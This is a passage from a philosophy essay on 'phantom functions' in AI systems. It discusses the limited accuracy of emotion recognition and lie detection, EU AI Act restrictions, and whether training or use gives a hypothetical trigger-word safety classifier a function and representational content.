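A system for recognising emotions differs from a mirror for deflecting bad qi because emotions exist and people often show them. But the system has to infer an emotion from only a face, a voice or some words. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on how people produce facial expressions, notes that people sometimes display emotions they don't feel, for social reasons, and that the same stimulus produces very different expressions in different people and even in the same person.

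The labels in large collections of emotional speech are usually observers' judgments of how a speaker seems to feel, rather than the speaker's own report. A network can learn to predict these judgments very well without being able to tell what anyone feels.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether networks trained on observers' labels could predict speakers' own reports. The speakers recorded monologues, then rated how excited or calm they felt, and how positive or negative. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, an audio network's predictions of excitement scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. For positive and negative feelings, the better networks' predictions scored about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

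More training of the same sort would probably not have helped much, because the observers did no better than the networks. The observers' labels did not agree with the speakers' on excitement (−0.04), and their agreement on positive and negative feelings was 0.30. Either the recordings contain little information about how excited the speakers felt, or people don't know how to use it.

More encouragingly, the same work found that agreement about positive and negative feelings rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something that a language model estimated to be of great personal importance to them. It also found that a network's ratings of excitement agreed with the speakers' own at 0.53 in another collection, made up of acted conversations. But those speakers rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves, so they may have been judging partly as observers.

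Results from studies of images are similarly mixed. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model that processes images and text described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions scored 0.860 for similarity in meaning to those of human observers, but only 0.693 for similarity to the people's own reports. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found that automatic scores of positive facial expressions closely followed how much joy people reported, but scores of negative expressions were not significantly related to how sad they felt.

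Describing how people appear is therefore an ordinary function of these systems, and some do it well. European Commission guidelines make a similar distinction. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, identifying a smile does not count as emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does.

The distinction matters because the EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition. The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The ban applies to inferences from biometric data (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*). Where emotion recognition is permitted, the Act classes it as high-risk (Statewatch, *Annex I*).

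The European Commission's *Recital 44* explains the Act's ban by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, their limited reliability, and the way expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations. This is weaker than a legal finding that emotion recognition is impossible. A system with limited reliability can still work some of the time, and it would be odd to make an exception for medical use if no system could ever work.

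The Act also justifies the ban on the grounds that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor and that monitoring emotions is intrusive. These reasons would apply at least as strongly to a system that worked perfectly, so the ban is not good evidence that recognising emotions is a phantom function.

A system could still have a phantom function because of what people use it for. Suppose call centres buy a system to find out how excited their staff feel during ordinary calls, but the recordings contain no information about this. Detecting felt excitement would be a phantom function, because it would explain why the managers use the system but no system could do it from those recordings. This would be true even if the system correctly detected which employees sounded excited.

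### Lie detection

Automated lie detectors that analyse words do better than chance. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Unaided people are right about 54 per cent of the time, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). The evidence about body language is more doubtful. *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* describes growing criticism that cues found in one setting don't carry over to others, and that researchers have overstated how strong the cues are.

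Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy at detecting lies from words has a ceiling of about 70 to 75 per cent. Large language models have not raised it, and researchers who code statements by hand reach about the same level. This may be because words carry only limited information about whether someone is lying. But Loconte and colleagues attribute much of the ceiling to poor data, so better research might raise it.

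A lie detector with an accuracy of 74.4 per cent can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 travellers are lying to border officers, and that the detector correctly classifies 74.4 per cent of the liars and the same share of the honest travellers. It would flag about 7 liars and 253 honest travellers, so fewer than 3 per cent of the people it flags would be lying.

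Whether this detector has a phantom function depends on what the officers do with it. If they use it to decide whom to question further, the travellers they pick are almost three times as likely to be lying as travellers picked at random, so the detector performs that function, though not very well. If they treat a flag as proof, this makes sense only if the detector can reliably identify individual liars. No detector seems able to do this now, and none ever will be if words and behaviour never carry enough information.

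EU law allows for such tools. The European Commission's online guide to the AI Act lists AI polygraphs for border control among high-risk uses, such as a system that analyses what a traveller says and does during an interview. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools doesn't seem to extend to inferring intentions.

Emotion recognition and lie detection resemble the fertility talisman more closely than safety classifiers do, because their problems affect the whole kind. A company can replace a bad safety classifier with a better one, but an officer who needs proof that a traveller is lying can't get it by buying another brand of lie detector. Still, many of these detectors are more like bug zappers in that they do better than chance at something close to their job, whereas a talisman does nothing to promote fertility.

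Their failures, like those of talismans, are also hard to notice. An officer who turns away an honest traveller may never find out that the traveller was telling the truth. Even researchers often can't check whether a statement is true. Loconte and colleagues found that only 36 of 289 research reports, about 12 per cent, used fully verifiable statements.

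## Whether training gives a component a different function, and what it then represents

The trigger-word classifier flags every request containing a word such as "kill", so it can't separate harmful from harmless requests when the words alone don't show which is which. But it detects trigger words very well, and it does so because training shaped it to. Detecting them may therefore be its function. If so, the classifier is working as it should, and the only error is in the developers' description of its function.

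### Loss reduction as a source of function

Philosophers who base functions on history often accept that learning, as well as natural selection, can create them. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson counts trial-and-error learning as a kind of selection that can give something a function within one individual's lifetime. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of a child who learns to repeat a clap because it made a parent smile. Making the parent smile is now a function of the clapping, whatever the child's ancestors did.

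Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends this idea to neural networks. One of his examples is AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. A pattern of activity inside it might occur mostly for pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights through which this pattern produces the output "panda", because that output is usually right. For Butlin, the function of such a pattern is the effect that caused training to stabilize it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly tie the function of a set of weights to its role in reducing the loss.

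Applied to the trigger-word classifier, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training alters weights that make the loss higher than it need be and leaves alone weights that keep it low.
2. A part of a trained network therefore has its present weights because of what it did to lower the loss.
3. If a part has its present form because of what it did during learning, then doing that is its function.
4. The trigger-word classifier lowered the loss by responding to trigger words.
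5. Its function is therefore to respond to trigger words, which it does.

Learning appears in the third step because not everything that persists through its effects has a function. In a well-known counterexample to Wright's formula, a gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin treats learning differently because, like natural selection, it can build up complex abilities and make a system produce the same outcome reliably. Learning procedures also have their own functions, which come from evolution or designers.

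### One network instead of many copies

In natural selection, organisms differ and the more successful ones leave more offspring. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network, with no competing networks or offspring. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction of lower loss.

This second difference is a bigger problem for the argument than it may seem. In the first worked example, the training program raised the small output head's weight from 0 to 0.1 because it had calculated that a small increase would lower the loss. No head with a weight of 0.1 had yet classified anything, so past success at that weight doesn't explain why the weight became 0.1.

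The best reply concerns why a weight stays where it is. With the proportions of the first test, training settles when the classifier gives *p* = 0.9 for requests with a trigger word. Of the 500 such requests, 450 are harmful, with an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 each, and 50 are harmless, with an error of 0.9 each. The errors add up to

450 × (−0.1) + 50 × 0.9 = 0

The slope is zero, so the weight stops moving. If it drifted, the errors would no longer cancel and the next training steps would push it back. The weight keeps its value because of outputs the classifier actually produces, which is the kind of history Butlin's account requires.

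*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training as the selection of the most "fit" weights. This is only an analogy, since there is no population to select from. But Shea treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that on views like his, learning may be enough to create functions without selection. The lack of a population therefore shows that training isn't much like evolution, but leaves open whether training can create functions.

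Preston can still reject the third step. On her account, a thing has a proper function only if people reproduce things of its kind, and a training run reproduces nothing. Responding to trigger words is therefore at most a system function of the trained part.

### Parts that survive without helping

The second step is false for some weights. The slope for a weight in the head is (p − y)h, so if the incoming number *h* is 0 for every training request, the slope is always 0 and training never changes the weight. Suppose one weight receives a nonzero number only when a request contains a rare symbol that never appears in the training data. That weight keeps its random starting value. If the value is large and positive, the finished classifier will tend to flag any request with the symbol, but this tendency never lowered the loss, so it has no function on Butlin's account.

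Other parts carry information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use that information. We therefore have to show, for each part, that one of its effects helped during training.

Shea's own theory is stricter still. What he calls *task functions* belong to the outputs of a whole system, not to its components. An output F is a task function of a system when

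1. the system produces F in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions, and
2. either evolution, learning or F's contribution to an organism's survival has stabilized F, or somebody designed the system to produce F.

On Shea's definition, a system can thus get a task function from design instead of history, but only if it could perform that function at some point. If developers design a classifier to detect harm and it never does so, detecting harm is not its task function. The definition does allow for a system that can no longer perform its function, like a broken corkscrew.

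### What exactly lowered the loss

Before training, the classifier's loss was 0.69 on every request. After training, it was about 0.11 on each of the 900 requests the classifier got right and 2.3 on each of the 100 it got wrong, an average of about 0.33. The loss fell only on the 900 requests where trigger words and harm went together, and it rose on the other 100.

This makes the fourth step less secure. We could equally say that the classifier lowered the loss by separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and that it did this by responding to trigger words, much as a heart circulates blood by contracting. Shea points out that when a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to reinforce the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. Responding to trigger words seems to contribute indirectly, as moving the arm does.

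The classifier lowered the loss directly by matching the labels, whether or not they were correct. So its function could be to respond to trigger words, to detect harm or to match the labels. It did all of these during training, at least much of the time, so none of them is a phantom function. On any theory that bases a part's function on how it lowered the loss, the function must be something the part actually did, so it can't be a phantom function, however people use the part afterwards.

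A part can also have one function from training and another from use. Suppose a wild plant makes a bitter chemical that evolved to keep insects away, and farmers grow the plant for centuries as a cure for baldness, which it can't cure. Curing baldness is still a phantom function of the crop, even though the chemical has a biological function too. Similarly, training could shape a classifier to respond to trigger words while companies keep copying it to detect less obvious harm. So I think the argument from training is less of a rival to Preston's account than it first appears.

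### Present use and present pressure

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects training history as the source of functions in AI systems. People who study a network's internals usually want to know how its parts help with the tasks we use it for now, which may differ from the task it was trained on. For example, a chatbot trained to predict the next word may be used to answer factual questions. The paper therefore proposes *deployment functions*. A system has the function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X, and a component has the function of doing Y if it contributes to the system's function by doing Y.

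On this account, a component can have a function even if nobody knows what it contributes. Roman concrete lasted in seawater because certain minerals in it formed structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, on this view. The example is a reply to the philosopher Hurshman, who argued that the parts of opaque networks can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the parts do.

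On this account, the trigger-word classifier as a whole has the function of detecting harm if companies use it for that. Its trigger-word weight contributes by responding to trigger words, so that is the weight's function, as in the argument from training. A head that flags requests at random contributes nothing. The proposal is meant to allow for components that malfunction by failing to make their "characteristic contribution", but it is hard to say what that contribution would be for a head of this kind if no such head has ever contributed anything.

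Rosa Cao discusses another view that does not depend on history, on which a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do now, and she notes that the idea extends to learning. For a network, the natural measure of pressure is the slope of the loss, which depends on the data. If the developers continued training the classifier on the balanced second test, the slope would be +0.2, so training would bring the trigger-word weight back down. If they froze the weights, there would be no pressure, so a classifier in everyday use might have no function of this sort, which is a strange result for a tool that people rely on.

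### What the classifier's verdict represents

When the classifier flags "How do I kill a process?", we naturally say that it has represented a harmless request as harmful. This could be a claim about the word it prints or about the high value of *p* inside the network. The printed word "harmful" means harmful because people use it that way, so the verdict is false. Shea similarly says that databases may represent whatever their programmers intend, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's sentences can be true or false because of its designers' intentions. It is harder to say what the high value of *p* represents, apart from anyone's interpretation of it.

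According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, *teleosemantics* is a family of theories on which a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. On a standard version, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. For example, if a certain activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them survive by carrying information about flies, the same activity in a frog today represents flies.

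Functions matter here because a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Fodor's *disjunction problem*. If a state represented whatever caused it, a high *p* would represent "harmful or contains a trigger word", and the classifier could never be wrong. A function makes error possible by setting a standard that some of those causes don't meet.

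There are three main readings of a high *p*, and they give different verdicts on the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

| A high *p* represents | Flagging "How do I kill a process?" | Passing a harmful request with no trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trigger words | Right | Right |
| Nothing determinate | Neither | Neither |

The best case for saying that a high *p* represents harm rests on what uses the signal. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies Millikan's distinction between the producer and the consumer of a signal to monkeys' calls, and holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that respond determines what a call means. In the classifier, the consumer is the rule that blocks a request when *p* is high. Blocking serves its purpose only if the request is harmful, so on this view a high *p* would represent harm.

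Frequent mistakes don't rule this out. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. However, developers may add the blocking rule only after training, which weakens this reading. The rule's past success then didn't shape the weights, and the rule gets its purpose from the developers. In that case *p* represents harm much as the printed word "harm" does, through people's intentions.

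Karen Neander's theory bases what a state represents on what it has the function of responding to. According to Shea, she holds that the relevant state in a toad responds to small, dark, moving objects, even though it evolved because such objects were often food. By the same reasoning, a high *p* represents trigger words. This reading predicts the classifier's behaviour perfectly in both tests, whereas reading *p* as harm fits only half of its verdicts in the second.

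*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that nearly, but not perfectly, carries out a computation for judging whether two shapes are the same. When it gives a wrong label, we can naturally say that part of it misrepresents two different shapes as the same, because the network almost always tracks sameness. The trigger-word classifier, by contrast, stops tracking harm whenever harmful text lacks trigger words or harmless text contains them. The drawback of saying that the classifier represents trigger words is that it then never misrepresents anything, so we have to explain its failures by saying that people gave it the wrong job.

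The component may represent nothing determinate. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) cites Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate. If nearly all the small dark things near ancestral frogs were flies, the frogs' success doesn't settle whether their internal state represents flies or small dark things. The classifier has the same problem, because all its gains came from requests where trigger words and harm occurred together.

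The labels are another candidate for what a trained component represents. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning, the further training of a language model, directs the model's representations towards human beliefs, partly as annotators express them. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, argue that when human raters reward a model for truthful answers, the standard depends on how the world is, so the model gains the function of producing true statements. The two views differ most where raters make regular mistakes, since training then rewards the mistakes.

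For the imagined classifier, I would choose trigger words, because *p* followed them in the 100 requests that had either harm or trigger words but not both. That reason matters if the aim is to explain the classifier's behaviour, but someone who cares more about what the signal is for could reasonably prefer harm.

### Why a phantom function is a weak basis for content

Now take a head that flags requests at random, and suppose that companies keep copying it to detect harm although nothing of its kind ever could. Detecting harm is then its phantom function. It may seem to follow that a high *p* represents harm and is simply unreliable. But on theories that require past success, it doesn't:

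1. A high *p* represents harm only if it has the function of carrying information about harm.
2. It has that function only if earlier states of the kind carried such information, and this helps to explain why the present ones exist.
3. No state of the kind has ever carried information about harm.
4. A high *p* therefore doesn't represent harm.

The nervous prey animal is different, because some of its ancestors' alarms were correct and saved their lives. Content can survive a great many errors, but on these theories it can't begin with nothing else. The same goes for the network that learned to predict a feng shui consultant's verdicts. Its output may represent the verdicts, but not bad qi, which has never affected anything. (Defenders of these theories must then explain in some other way how people manage to think about qi.)

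We could try dropping the requirement of past success for representation, as Preston did for proper functions, and say that a state represents whatever would make sense of how people use it. The random head's *p* would then represent harm. But Shea wants content to explain behaviour, with correct representation explaining success and misrepresentation explaining failure. If the random head passes a request for bomb-making instructions, saying that it misrepresented the request as harmless doesn't help explain why, since it would have been just as likely to pass a request for a bread recipe. Preston doesn't need to defend this extension, because her criterion is about what artifacts are for, not what their internal states represent.
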